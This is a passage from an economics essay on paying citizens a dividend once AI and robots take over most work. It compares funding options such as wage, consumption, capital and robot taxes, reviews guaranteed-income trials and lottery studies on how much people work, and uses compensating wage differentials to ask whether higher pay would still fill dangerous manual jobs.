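Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare plans by how much control they give citizens over the assets that produce the income. Under philanthropy, the owners of robots choose to share and citizens control nothing. A UBI gives people slightly more control, because they can vote for the lawmakers who tax and regulate companies. With a public wealth fund, the state can also act as a shareholder, and it keeps its shares if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital lets citizens vote as shareholders. The plan with the most control, which Trammell and Ho offer mainly to illustrate the idea, gives each citizen some equipment with a switch that could turn it off or even destroy it.

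Their concern is that a government might stop paying people whose work no longer matters. Strikes helped workers gain political power after the Industrial Revolution, and people can't strike if machines do everything. But rich countries already make large payments to people who don't work, especially the elderly, and these payments don't have to end. People could also spend a UBI on shares if they wanted more control. Trammell and Ho see three reasons why a government might still provide the shares itself. People might save too little, wide ownership might protect everyone from a powerful few, and a large fund might invest more cheaply than millions of individuals.

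This comparison assumes that robots can do all physical work. If they can't, a crew that keeps the water running can still strike, so a government would find that crew harder to ignore. But many of the people who depend most on the dividend would not be on a crew and would not have that power.

How much control a plan gives people over capital also doesn't determine whether joining a crew pays. A UBI and universal basic capital are far apart on Trammell and Ho's scale, yet neither takes anything away from a person who starts work. Unemployment insurance and wage insurance both leave companies with their existing owners, but unemployment benefits stop when a person takes a job, while wage insurance tops up their pay if the new job pays less than the old one.

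| Plan | Who controls the capital | What happens to the payment when a recipient takes a job |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | The company's owners | Undecided |
| Basic income | The companies' owners, under laws that citizens can influence by voting | No change, if everyone really receives it |
| Alaska's fund and the OpenAI and Sanders funds | The state, as a shareholder | No change |
| Universal basic capital | Citizens, as shareholders | No change |
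| Unemployment insurance | The companies' owners | It usually shrinks or stops |
| Wage insurance | The companies' owners | It starts, if the new job pays less than the old one |

A made-up example shows how much the last column matters. Suppose the dividend is $12,000 a year and a part-time job on the crew pays $20,000 for 1,000 hours of work. With an unconditional dividend, a crew member has $32,000. If the government withdraws 50 cents of the dividend for every dollar earned, the crew member loses $10,000 of it and has $22,000. Someone who doesn't work has $12,000 in either case. So withdrawal cuts the gain from each hour of work from $20 to $10.

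Governments withdraw payments because it saves a lot of money. In a group of 100 adults, of whom 60 have this job, the unconditional dividend costs $1.2 million. With the withdrawal it costs $600,000, because each worker keeps only $2,000 of it. If the government paid everyone in full and raised the other $600,000 by taxing the 60 workers' wages, which total $1.2 million, the tax rate would have to be 50%. Each worker would then receive the full $12,000 and pay $10,000 in tax, ending up with $22,000, the same as with the withdrawal.

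A dividend can therefore be called unconditional and still reward work poorly. But the same 50% rates affect a full-time pipefitter earning $60,000 quite differently.

| Annual wage | Unconditional dividend, with no tax on wages | Dividend withdrawn at 50 cents per dollar | Unconditional dividend, with a 50% tax on wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $20,000 | $32,000 | $22,000 | $22,000 |
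| $60,000 | $72,000 | $60,000 | $42,000 |

Withdrawal stops once a worker has earned $24,000, because the whole dividend has been taken back. A pipefitter who earns more than that keeps all of the $500 from an extra night call-out, but would keep only $250 under the 50% wage tax. A part-time worker who earns less than $24,000 keeps $250 of an extra $500 under either plan. So withdrawal mainly discourages people from starting on a crew or working part-time, while the wage tax also discourages experienced workers from taking on more hours.

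Some economists would go further than protecting the reward for work and limit payments to people who do some work. Korinek and Juelfs, cited by Korinek and Lockwood, argue against this, finding that a work requirement is worthwhile only if work has benefits that people overlook, such as social contact or structure in their day. Their argument applies to a world where labour has lost most of its economic value, so it doesn't settle how to treat a crew that a whole town depends on.

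### Which taxes fall on the people who still work?

Trammell and Ho set aside the question of how governments would raise the money, but it matters a lot to the crew because many governments now rely mostly on taxing wages.

Korinek and Lockwood show why wage taxes won't be enough if labour's share of income falls. In their model, people work less when they take home less of their pay. If ε measures how strongly they react and s is labour's share of income, a wage tax raises the most money at a rate of 1/(1 + εs), which brings in s/(1 + εs) of total output. As s approaches zero, so does the share of output the tax can raise.

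In the town from the first section, labour's share of output fell from 60% to 5%. Suppose ε is 0.5, so that a 10% cut in take-home pay reduces hours by about 5%. With a labour share of 60%, the tax rate on wages that raises the most revenue is 77%, and it brings in 46% of output. With a labour share of 5%, that rate rises to 98% and the revenue falls to under 5% of output. The crew would keep about 2 cents of every dollar they earn, and in the model people would work 84% fewer hours than with no tax.

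In the same model, losing that many hours lowers output by only about 9%, because Korinek and Lockwood use a formula with an elasticity of substitution of 1, which lets machines make up for much of the missing labour. A town with nobody to repair its mains could lose far more. They also assume that machines will eventually do virtually all work, including physical work. The high wage tax is therefore a warning about revenue rather than a recommendation, and it would do more damage in a town that still needed its repair crews.

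The town also could not fund a dividend from wages. Paying $12,000 to each of 5,000 adults would cost $60 million, but wages make up only $15 million of the $300 million the town produces. Even a 100% wage tax would cover only a quarter of the cost, and only if everyone kept working for nothing.

Korinek and Lockwood's main alternative for this kind of economy is a consumption tax. A constant consumption tax has the same effect as a wage tax combined with a one-time levy on existing wealth. If the consumption tax rate is τ, the equivalent rate on both is τ/(1 + τ), so a 25% tax added to prices works like a 20% tax on wages and existing wealth.

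If everyone in the town spends all of their income, a 25% consumption tax raises the required $60 million. A crew member earning $40,000 can then buy only $32,000 worth of goods. This worker is still much better off than under a tax on wages alone, because people with large fortunes pay most of the tax. The $12,000 dividend also loses value, since it buys only $9,600 worth of goods.

Economists like this tax because it doesn't make saving less attractive than spending. Owners who reinvest their profits pay the tax only when they spend them. But it has practical limits, such as tax evasion. It also makes paid services more expensive relative to doing things yourself. Korinek and Lockwood give the example of washing dishes by hand instead of using a dishwasher. If a town taxes cleaners' and plumbers' bills, more people will mop their own floors and attempt their own repairs, leaving less paid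 work for cleaners and plumbers.

A tax on income from capital would leave the crew's wages alone at first. In the town, owners receive $285 million, so a 21% tax would pay for the whole dividend. Growiec and colleagues find that a UBI funded by a capital tax reduces inequality, both while some tasks still need people and after machines have taken over everything. They find that spending the money on wage subsidies reduces inequality less, so a town that rewarded its crews this way would give up some equality.

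Capital taxes can still hurt workers indirectly, since investors may buy fewer machines. In the made-up economy from the previous section, with an elasticity of 0.5, cutting machine input from 10 units to 5 would lower the wage from 1.65 to 1.39. Capital is also easier to move abroad than people. For reasons like these, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the normal return on capital, the minimum return investors need to invest, only as a backup when consumption taxes can't raise enough. They would rely on it mainly in a later economy where AI systems absorb resources that people never consume.

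Taxing economic rents avoids much of this problem. A rent is any return above what investors need to go ahead with an investment. If investors would build a data centre for an 8% return and it earns 30%, the government could tax away much of the other 22 percentage points and they would still build it. An AI windfall is a rent, so taxing it could fund a dividend without lowering the crew's wages or the number of excavators.

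Rents are hard to recognise. Imagine ten companies that each spend $1 billion on a risky robot, and only one succeeds, earning $12 billion. Together the ten made only $2 billion on $10 billion of spending, though the winner's profit looks like a huge windfall. If companies expected a heavy tax on the winner, fewer of them would try. Land is easier to tax because nobody can move it or make less of it. But Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5% of total income. In the town, that would be less than $15 million, under a quarter of what the dividend costs.

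Sanders's tax on shares resembles the levy on existing wealth in Korinek and Lockwood's comparison. A surprise levy doesn't discourage past investment, because the investment has already happened. Korinek and Lockwood still consider it impractical, partly because it looks like confiscation and investors might expect another one. The tax also wouldn't be a surprise to companies that have yet to reach the bill's threshold. The bill covers companies in advanced robotics, so anyone planning to build a pipe-repair robot would know that half of the shares might go to the fund. That would make it harder to raise money for machines that could take over the worst physical jobs.

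A tax on each robot would have a similar effect but would do more for the crew's pay. In a town with 40 bursts a year, a 20% tax on the imaginary pipe-repair robot would raise the maximum each crew member could charge from $62.50 to $75 an hour. The town would pay more for repairs, and people would keep doing them for longer.

Growiec and colleagues also describe a plan by Larsen and colleagues of the AI Futures Project to limit the total number of robots and the amount of computing power. Governments would auction permits to build them and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". This would raise money from the companies that make the machines. But a tight limit on robots would also leave more physical work for people to do, while the dividend would make it easier for them to refuse that work.

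A tax on AI software wouldn't apply to the crew's tools. Growiec and colleagues cite their earlier finding that it may be better to tax AI than traditional capital once office workers are at a disadvantage compared with manual workers, as they are in the town. One method is a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Korinek and Lockwood would charge it only on consumers' own use of AI, so a water company using AI to find leaks wouldn't pay it.

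Growiec and colleagues doubt that a token tax could fund a dividend for long. As AI becomes abundant, its share of income shrinks, and income shifts to whatever is still scarce. In their model, if some essential tasks still need people, part of that income goes to those people as wages. To keep paying the dividend, a government would then have to tax capital or consumption instead, or tax the wages of the people it needed to keep working.

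## Do people work less when they receive unconditional cash?

An unconditional dividend doesn't change what an hour of work pays, but people may still work less because they need the money less. Economists call this the income effect. Suppose a cleaner works 40 hours a week at $20 an hour and spends the $100 from the last five hours on part of the week's groceries. A dividend of $12,000 a year, or about $230 a week, covers the groceries. The last $100 now buys something less urgent, while five free hours are worth as much to the cleaner as before. Some cleaners in this position will drop the hours, and others will still want the $100.

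Economists often measure the income effect as the earnings people give up for each dollar they receive. If people gave up 25 cents per dollar, a $12,000 dividend would lower a household's earnings by $3,000 and leave it $9,000 better off. Cash could also lead people to work more, by paying for child care or for repairs to a car they need to get to a job. So researchers have to measure the effect, and the most reliable way is to give cash to randomly chosen people and compare them with others who get little or nothing.

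### A thousand people on $1,000 a month

One of the largest and most careful trials, described in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), ran in Texas and Illinois from November 2020 to October 2023, with some funding from Sam Altman. The research organisation OpenResearch enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 whose household income was at most three times the federal poverty line. Everyone received $50 a month at first, partly so that the researchers could see who was likely to drop out. The researchers then randomly chose 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while the other 2,000 stayed on $50. Nobody had to work, or even answer the surveys, to keep the money. The larger payment equalled 40% of the average recipient's household income before the trial, which was about $29,900 a year.

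The $50 payments helped the researchers keep in touch with the comparison group, and 96% of all participants answered the final main survey. For many participants, the researchers could also check the answers against wages that employers had reported to the state. The paper's January 2026 revision gives these results:

| Measure | Average on $50 a month | Effect of getting $1,000 instead |
|---|---|---|
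| Share of participants in work | 63% | Down 4.1 percentage points |
| Participant's weekly hours | 30.3 | Down 1.3 |
| Weekly hours of participant and partner together | 40.7 | Down 2.5 |
| Participant's yearly income, without the payments | About $33,500 | Down about $1,800 |
| Household's yearly income, without the payments | About $48,200 | Down about $3,200 |

Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. For each dollar of cash received, the recipient's income fell by about 16 cents and the household's by about 28 cents, not counting the cash itself. Recipients were still much better off, since they kept the $12,000 a year.

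Most of the drop came from people being out of work rather than working shorter weeks. Low-paid jobs often leave little choice over hours, and 44% of the participants who had a job before the trial wanted to work more or fewer hours. Recipients were 2.3 percentage points less likely to have a job according to the surveys, and 6.6 points less likely according to employers' reports. Employers' reports miss some contract and gig work, so Vivalt and colleagues prefer the combined figure of 4.1 points.

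OpenResearch's earlier summary, *Key Findings*, reports slightly different falls in employment (about 2 percentage points in the second and third years) and individual earnings (about $1,500 a year). It reports the same fall in work time, 1.3 hours a week.

Recipients spent the extra time mainly on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues ruled out even small increases in the time recipients spent on child care, exercise, looking for work or improving their skills. Younger recipients may have studied more, but the evidence for that is weak.

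Supporters of cash payments often hope that people will use the security to hold out for better jobs. Recipients did seem to become choosier. Their spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer, on top of an average of 7.8 months, and more of them looked for a job, yet they sent off fewer applications. But the researchers found no improvement in the jobs of employed participants across 35 main measures, covering pay, benefits, training, stability and daily life at work. Recipients' hourly wages were 13 cents lower, and the data rule out a gain of more than 58 cents.

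This result covers only what one worker can gain by searching longer. The recipients were scattered across 19 counties, so hardly any employer could have noticed that its applicants had become choosier. A warehouse that lost half its applicants at once might improve its heating or its shift pattern, but this trial could not test that.

The effect on work grew as the trial went on. The Pathways to Work Evidence Clearinghouse, a US government service that reviews employment research, gives the trial's findings its highest quality rating. It puts the employment gap, based on employers' reports, at 3.7 percentage points after a year and a half and 7.0 points in the eleventh quarter. The gap seems to have narrowed towards the end, when recipients searched harder for jobs because the payments were about to stop, which would not happen with a permanent dividend.

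### Why smaller trials seem to disagree

A German trial is often cited as evidence that people don't work less. It paid 107 of its more than two million applicants €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021. Participants were 21 to 40, lived alone and had incomes between €1,100 and €2,600 a month. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compares the 107 with 1,580 others and finds that employment was the same in both groups. Susann Fiedler, who co-led the trial, concludes in WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026) that financial security does not automatically make people stop working.

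She is right that there was no rush to quit. But with only 107 recipients, the true effect on employment could be anywhere within about 5 percentage points of zero, a range that includes the American trial's 4.1-point fall. The other German results look much like the American ones, but they are less certain. Recipients worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, and about 5 in 100 moved out of full-time work, though either change could be chance. Employers' spending on them, including social insurance, fell by €145 a month, or 12 cents for each euro of basic income. American recipients' own income fell by a similar amount, 16 cents per dollar.

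Reviews of many trials can also leave opposite impressions. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 American pilots that began between 2017 and 2025. Thirty of them assigned payments at random and published results on employment. On average, the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points. But in the four pilots with at least 500 recipients, which had 55% of the thirty pilots' recipients, the payments lowered it by 3.2 points. The other 26 must therefore have averaged a rise of about 1.4 points.

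The small pilots deserve much less weight. Half of the thirty paid 151 people or fewer. If a pilot compares 151 recipients with 175 other people, and about half of each group would have a job anyway, chance alone can easily move the measured difference by 10 percentage points in either direction. The reported effects range from a 19-point fall in employment to a 20-point rise. In the average pilot, 37% of participants also dropped out, and the people who stop answering surveys may be those whose working lives changed most. Some pilots counted unpaid care at home as a job.

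The Economic Security Project campaigns for guaranteed income and has funded pilots. Its report *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) draws on more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment, because full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of programmes. This count gives a pilot with 50 recipients the same weight as one with 1,000. A rise in work among recipients may also have nothing to do with the cash. In OpenResearch's trial, which ran when the pandemic was ending and employers were hiring, the share of recipients in work rose from 58% to 72%, but it also rose from 59% to 74% in the comparison group, who received $50 a month.

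### Money for life

Lottery winners can keep their money for life, so their behaviour may be a better guide to a permanent dividend. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used tax records to follow about 90,000 working-age Americans who won at least $30,000 between 1999 and 2016. It compared winners with people who won in later years, since the two groups differed only in when they won. Winners' wages fell by about 10% in the first year and stayed lower.

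To compare prizes with regular payments, Golosov and colleagues calculated how much extra income each prize would provide per year if spread over the winner's lifetime. The average was about $8,000. For each extra dollar of this income, household earnings fell by about 50 cents, nearly twice the 28 cents in OpenResearch's trial. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics centre at the University of Chicago, this research implies that a basic income of $12,000 would cut average household earnings, which are roughly $50,000, by more than $6,000, even before counting any effect of the taxes needed to pay for it.

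Part of the gap between the two American results probably comes from differences in the participants' ages and incomes. The lottery winners were 44 on average and the trial participants 30, and many of the winners had good incomes. Winners in the top quarter by income cut their yearly earnings by $3.10 for every $100 they won, compared with $1.30 in the bottom quarter. In OpenResearch's trial, too, people above the poverty line reduced their earnings more than people below it. If that pattern holds for manual workers, a well-paid pipefitter might give up more pay per dollar of dividend than a cleaner. But the cleaner might be more likely to quit, because low-income winners were more than twice as likely as high-income winners to stop working after winning the same amount.

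Swedish lottery winners cut their earnings less than American winners did. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. A prize of one million kronor, about $140,000, lowered yearly earnings by about 11,000 kronor, or 5.5% of the average. They estimate that, over a lifetime, people who win at 20 give up 17 cents of earnings per dollar won, and people who win at 60 give up 4 cents. Golosov and colleagues find that the American response is still clearly larger when they measure earnings and prizes the same way for both countries, and they warn against using one country's figure for another.

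In standard economic theory, people who know that payments will stop after three years should save about 90% of the money and spread it over the rest of their lives. They would then spend only about $95 a month more and hardly change how much they work. OpenResearch's recipients instead used nearly all of the money as it arrived, either on goods and services or on time off, so their response is closer to what a permanent dividend might produce than the theory implies.

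The effect on work measured in a three-year trial could be smaller or larger than the effect of lifelong payments. Someone with a good job may keep it during the trial because it would be hard to get back, but leave it if the payments were for life. Someone else may take a long break during the trial because it is the only time they will be able to afford one.

### Payments that shrink as people earn more

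In the 1970s, the United States tested a negative income tax, which pays people with low incomes and reduces the payment as they earn more. These experiments had about 8,700 participants and often come up in debates about basic income. Corinth and Mayhew leave them out of their count because the payments fell as earnings rose. Like the dividend with withdrawal in the previous section, a negative income tax gives people two reasons to work less: they have more money, and they gain less from each hour of work. An unconditional dividend gives only the first reason, so a drop in work under the negative income tax would be weak evidence of how people would respond to an unconditional dividend.

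Finland's 2017–2018 trial, by contrast, compared a basic income with ordinary unemployment benefits. People on the basic income had more to gain from working, which might have led more of them to take jobs. Bernhard and colleagues report that the researchers found no effect on employment. The better reward for working may have cancelled out an income effect, or both may have been small.

Governments can also make a payment depend on having a job. A programme called Paycheck Plus gave low-paid American workers without dependent children a larger tax credit. Vivalt and colleagues note that it raised employment by 2 to 3 percentage points in New York, while the rise of about one point in Atlanta could have been chance. In their own trial, which paid people whether or not they worked, employment fell.

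### What the studies reveal about manual jobs

None of these studies provides a separate estimate for manual occupations, so we can't tell from them whether pipefitters, care workers or cleaners cut back more than clerks. Vivalt and colleagues split their results by income, education, age, sex, state and whether participants had children, Golosov and colleagues by income, and Cesarini and colleagues by age, education and sex.

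Education is the nearest substitute, and the findings on it differ between the United States and Sweden. American recipients without a bachelor's degree seem to have reduced their work and income more than graduates did, though the subgroups are too small for much confidence. In Sweden, the response was much the same at every education level. Swedish lottery winners were also no more likely than others to change their employer, industry or occupation, which suggests that people who receive money don't automatically leave hard jobs for pleasant ones. But hard jobs may be less hard in Sweden, and most of the prizes were small.

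Health may matter more in physical jobs than in office jobs. American recipients were 4.2 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to report a health problem or disability that limited the work they could do. Vivalt and colleagues can't tell whether this was because recipients saw doctors more often or because they were justifying to themselves why they weren't working. The difference had faded by the final survey. OpenResearch describes Tessa, who had a brain injury and was working 20 hours a week in a warehouse while her physical health declined. She quit, lived on the payments and had surgery that she had been putting off. A dividend would help people like her leave work that harms them. They would benefit even if the warehouse were left short of staff.

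The average effect could also hide a much larger one in the worst jobs. A fall of 4.1 points from 63% means that about 6.5% of the people who would have been working were not. If a dividend had the same effect in a town with 1,000 workers, 65 would leave their jobs. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 do dirty or dangerous physical work. If workers left every job at the same rate, the town would lose 13 of those 200, but if half of the leavers came from the hard jobs, it would lose about 33, or one in six. The trial's average result fits both cases equally well.

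### What if the dividend were several times larger?

The 28 cents is itself uncertain, which is one reason not to multiply it by whatever dividend an AI windfall might pay for. When researchers asked for a single figure for the household's total income, recipients' answers were about $4,300 a year lower than the comparison group's, a fall of 38 cents per dollar received. For participants' own income, the same kind of question gave a fall of $2,400, while more detailed job-by-job answers and employers' reports pointed to about $1,800. Vivalt and colleagues therefore reduced the household figure in the same proportion, to $3,200, and divided it by the extra $11,400 a year that recipients got, to get 28 cents. Even if their adjustment is right, sampling error leaves a range of roughly 16 to 41 cents.

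A dividend for everyone would also give many households more money than the trial did. OpenResearch paid one person per household, so a couple in the trial received at most $12,000. A dividend of $12,000 for every adult would give a couple $24,000.

The table illustrates how much less a household would earn with a dividend if it would earn $50,000 without one. Each row applies a different rule, and the results quickly diverge.

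| Earnings given up per dollar of dividend | $12,000 dividend | $24,000 dividend | $48,000 dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 cents, as for the youngest Swedish winners | $2,040 | $4,080 | $8,160 |
| 28 cents, as in OpenResearch's trial | $3,360 | $6,720 | $13,440 |
| 28 cents up to $12,000, then 50 cents | $3,360 | $9,360 | $21,360 |
| 50 cents, as for US lottery winners | $6,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 |

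At $48,000 a year, the household would give up between 16% and 48% of its earnings. The second and third rows show the same result for the payment OpenResearch tested, so the trial gives no reason to prefer either, but they differ by nearly $8,000 for the largest payment.

Golosov and colleagues found that lottery winners of $30,000 to $300,000 cut their earnings by more than $5.50 a year for every $100 they won, while winners of more than $1 million cut theirs by less than $1. This doesn't mean that people with larger prizes work more, because the response per dollar has to fall once people have quit and have no more earnings to lose. Someone who earns $35,000, wins $5 million and never works again has given up only 70 cents a year for every $100. A very large dividend could therefore reduce earnings only slightly per dollar and still leave nobody to do essential physical work, such as repairing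 water mains.

Jobs with fixed hours create a further problem. If a repair crew needs its members for whole shifts, each of them must either stay or leave, and each would leave if the dividend were large enough. OpenResearch's trial gives a rough idea of how many people would leave for less than $1,000 a month, but not of how many would leave only for an amount between $1,000 and $4,000. Suppose that in one town, four workers in every hundred leave for each extra $1,000 a month, so 16 leave at $4,000. In another, four leave at $1,000, but half of the rest leave at $2,500 because that covers their rent and food. A trial at $1,000 a month would produce the same result in both towns.

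The German trial provides a little evidence about how a basic income affects people's reservation wage, the lowest pay at which they would take a given job. Recipients said they would need €2,424 a month after tax to accept a new job, and people in the comparison group said €2,497. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that receiving €1,200 a month made people hold out for higher pay. We don't know whether that would still be true at €4,000 a month.

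### When everyone gets the money

All of these trials paid a small number of people while those around them lived as before. Alaska's oil fund, by contrast, pays a dividend to nearly every resident every year. According to Bernhard and colleagues, a 2022 study by Jones and Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on the share of people in work and raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points.

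This is weak evidence about a dividend people could live on, because the Alaskan payment was only $1,606 in 2019. If people earned 28 cents less for each dollar they received, the payment would lower a person's earnings by about $450 a year. That is 1% of a $45,000 salary, which is hard to detect among everything else that affects pay.

Some Alaskans may also be working less even though employment there is steady. When everyone in a town has more to spend, its shops and restaurants need more staff, and the new jobs may draw as many people into work as the dividend leads to stop working. Trials that pay scattered individuals can't measure this effect. OpenResearch's recipients spent at least $284 a month more than the comparison group, but too few of them lived in the same neighbourhood to create many jobs there.

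Rough numbers show how the two effects could combine in a town with 5,000 adults. Suppose each adult gets $1,000 a month and spends an extra $284 of it, which adds up to about $17 million a year. If a third of this pays local workers, at $40,000 each, the town has about 140 new jobs to fill. If the share of adults in work also falls by 4.1 percentage points, 205 fewer people are working. The added spending supports employment if the town has idle workers, but otherwise makes it harder to find a plumber. The example assumes that the money comes from outside the town, for instance from the owners of AI companies. If residents paid for the dividend through a tax on what they buy, some of the extra spending would disappear.

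The trials also compare people who have a dividend with similar people who don't, in a world where both can find a range of jobs. In an economy where AI does the office work, a clerk who used to earn $60,000 and now has only a $12,000 dividend would be much poorer. The clerk may want physical work more than before, but would have no other kind to choose from. Vivalt and colleagues point out that their participants' choice of time off over income reflects the kind of work available to them. If the only jobs left were in drains, on roofs and on night shifts in care homes, people with a dividend might refuse them more often than the trial participants refused the jobs on offer in Dallas and Chicago in 2022.

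The most important limitation is that none of the trials paid enough people to affect wages or prices. When one of OpenResearch's 1,000 recipients left a warehouse job, the employer could hire someone without a dividend at the old wage. If everyone in the county had received $1,000 a month, the next applicant would have had a dividend too, and the employer might have had to offer more.

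## Would higher pay fill the hard jobs?

The extra pay the warehouse would have to offer depends on how unpleasant the job is and what people would have to live on if they turned it down. Economists call extra pay for dangerous, dirty, tiring or otherwise unattractive work a compensating wage differential. If these premiums work as the theory predicts, a town could pay a generous dividend and still keep its repair crew by paying the crew more.

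### Why hard jobs should pay more

Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776, Book I, Chapter X) that if one trade in a neighbourhood were clearly worse than the rest, people would desert it until its pay rose enough to make up for its drawbacks. At Newcastle, a coal miner paid by the piece earned about twice as much as a common labourer, and in many parts of Scotland about three times as much. Smith attributed the whole difference to the hardship, disagreeableness and dirt of the work. He thought that the public executioner, who had the most hated job, earned more for the amount of work than anyone in a common trade.

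Smith's argument requires that everyone be "perfectly free" to choose a job and to change it whenever they like. A miner who would go hungry if he quit does not have that freedom.

Williams (2015), in the MIT lecture slides *Equalizing wage differentials*, defines the compensating differential exactly. Let U(C, 0) be a person's well-being when they consume C and have a pleasant job, and U(C, 1) their well-being with the same consumption and an unpleasant job. If the pleasant job pays for consumption C₀, some higher amount C* makes U(C*, 1) = U(C₀, 0). The compensating differential is C* − C₀. For example, someone who would be equally happy sorting parcels for $40,000 or clearing sewers for $52,000 has a differential of $12,000.

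Another person might want only $3,000 extra to clear sewers, and some employers can make a job safe more cheaply than others. The economist Sherwin Rosen added both differences to the theory in papers from 1974 and 1986, which Mas (2025) explains in *Non-Wage Amenities*. An employer that can remove the danger for less than the premium does so, and the others pay the premium. The premium settles where the number of people willing to do dangerous work equals the number of dangerous jobs left.

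The last person hired therefore sets the premium for everyone. Suppose five people would want $1,000, $3,000, $6,000, $10,000 and $20,000 extra to do a dangerous job. Filling two of these jobs would take a premium of $3,000 each. Filling four would take $10,000 each, even for the person who would have accepted $1,000.

### Why many of them pay badly

In practice, the people who clean toilets at night often earn less than almost anyone else in the building. Mas finds that jobs with better conditions also tend to pay more, and that in 2014 benefits made up more than twice as large a share of compensation for high-paid Americans as for low-paid ones.

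Part of the explanation is skill. People who can command high pay usually take some of it as better conditions, so comparing cleaners with lawyers mostly shows what each could earn elsewhere. Mas describes a study by Stern that avoided this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person, using new biology PhDs who had several offers at once. For any one graduate, the jobs with more scientific freedom paid less, as the theory predicts. Across all the graduates, that pattern disappeared because the strongest candidates got offers with both more freedom and more money.

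Employers also have power over pay when their workers can't easily leave. More productive firms often give their staff both higher wages and better conditions, which creates what economists call a job ladder. Jobs on the bottom rungs are unsafe, unpleasant and badly paid. *The Long-Term Decline of the U.S. Job Ladder* (Engbom, Baksy and Caratelli, 2026) estimates that employed Americans are about half as likely as they were four decades ago to get a better-paying offer from another employer. By contrast, *The Changing Value of Employment and Its Implications* (Alonzo and Gallipoli) finds that compensating differentials have risen since 1980, particularly in occupations where workers now move around more. Both findings fit Smith's condition that workers be free to change jobs.

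Pay figures alone understate how badly off people in hard jobs are. *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States* (Maestas, Mullen and colleagues, 2023) finds that counting working conditions often widens the gaps between groups. In its data, as Mas reports them, American workers with a college degree earn about 68% more than those without one, and the gap grows to about 99% when the value of conditions such as flexible hours is included.

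Many people also take hard jobs because they have almost nothing else to live on. A dividend would change that directly.

### How a dividend raises the lowest acceptable pay

A made-up example shows by how much. Suppose a person's well-being from money is the natural logarithm of what they consume in a year, which means that a 10% rise in spending is worth the same to someone living on $20,000 as to someone living on $200,000. A hard job takes away an amount d of well-being. Someone who lives on a dividend D has well-being ln D. If they take the job at a wage w, they have ln(D + w) − d. The reservation wage, the lowest pay they would accept, makes the two equal:

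ln(D + w) − d = ln D, so D + w = De^d, and w = D(e^d − 1).

For someone with d = 0.2, the job has to raise their income by about 22%. That is $2,700 a year if the dividend is $12,000, and $13,300 if it is $60,000. The reservation wage is proportional to the dividend, so in this model a person with nothing will take a terrible job for almost any pay.

Now suppose d is spread evenly from 0 to 2 across all adults, the people who mind the work least take the jobs, and they all get the same wage. If the jobs require 10% of adults, the wage must be high enough to attract someone with d = 0.2, and if they require 40%, it must be high enough to attract someone with d = 0.8.

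| Share of adults needed | Pay each, with a $12,000 dividend | With a $60,000 dividend | With a $120,000 dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,700 | $13,300 | $26,600 |
| 20% | $5,900 | $29,500 | $59,000 |
| 40% | $14,700 | $73,500 | $147,100 |
| 60% | $27,800 | $139,200 | $278,400 |

The share of adults needed for hard work matters most. Doubling the dividend doubles the pay, but raising the share from 10% to 40% multiplies the pay by 5.5 and the total wage bill by 22. With a $60,000 dividend, the wage bill is about $1,300 per adult in the population if 10% of them must do hard work, a small expense for a country that could afford such a dividend. If 40% must, it is $29,400 per adult, almost half the dividend.

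Kording and Marinescu estimate that 30% of US workers have physical jobs. If six in ten adults work, that is 18% of adults, which may be roughly the share in a real country. At that share, the pay in this example would be about $26,000. These are take-home figures, so employers would have to pay twice as much if wages were taxed at 50%.

Other assumptions change the numbers a great deal:

- **Some people like the work.** If d runs from −0.5 to 1.5, a quarter of adults would do the jobs for nothing. Filling jobs for 40% would then take $21,000 each instead of $73,500.
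- **Not everyone can do it.** If only half of adults are strong or skilled enough, and they dislike the work as much as everyone else, then jobs for 10% of adults need a fifth of the capable ones and pay $29,500. Jobs for 40% need four-fifths of them and pay $237,000.
- **People have other income.** Someone with $40,000 a year from investments on top of a $60,000 dividend, and with d = 0.2, would want $22,100, not $13,300. The hard jobs would tend to go to people with the least other money.

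The assumption about how quickly extra money loses value matters even more. A person might want $2,700 to do the job with a $12,000 dividend. If the dividend rises to $60,000 and extra money loses value more slowly than the logarithm implies, so that well-being follows the square root of consumption, the person would want only about $5,800. If extra money loses value faster, so that well-being is minus one divided by consumption, the person would want about $580,000, and a few people who mind the work slightly more would refuse it at any price.

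The formula also compares having a job with having none, but most people choose between jobs. Suppose someone earns $40,000 in a pleasant job and could move to one that is worse by 0.2. With no dividend, they would want $8,900 extra. With a $60,000 dividend, they would want $22,100 extra, because each additional dollar is worth less to them. If the two jobs were equally pleasant, they would need no extra pay to move, with or without the dividend. This may explain why the German recipients of €1,200 a month asked for no more pay than others did to accept a new job, since they were not asked about a worse one.

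### How well the theory fits the evidence

Economists have tried for decades to measure compensating differentials, with mixed results. *Job Amenities and Earnings Inequality* repeats Brown's 1980 verdict, "some clear support for the theory but an uncomfortable number of exceptions". Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, reviews the problems with these studies. Early studies compared different people in different jobs, so they confused the effect of danger on pay with the effect of skill. Later ones followed the same people from job to job, which dealt with skill but exposed another problem, because people don't change jobs at random.

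*Estimating Compensating Wage Differentials with Endogenous Job Mobility* (Lavetti and Schmutte, 2018) used records of every formal job in Brazil from 2003 to 2010 and found that following the same workers made the bias worse. Mas reports the paper's estimates of how much more a job pays for each extra death per 1,000 full-time workers a year, converted here to percentages.

| What the comparison holds constant | Difference in pay |
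|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% lower |
| Education, experience, race, occupation and industry | 32% higher |
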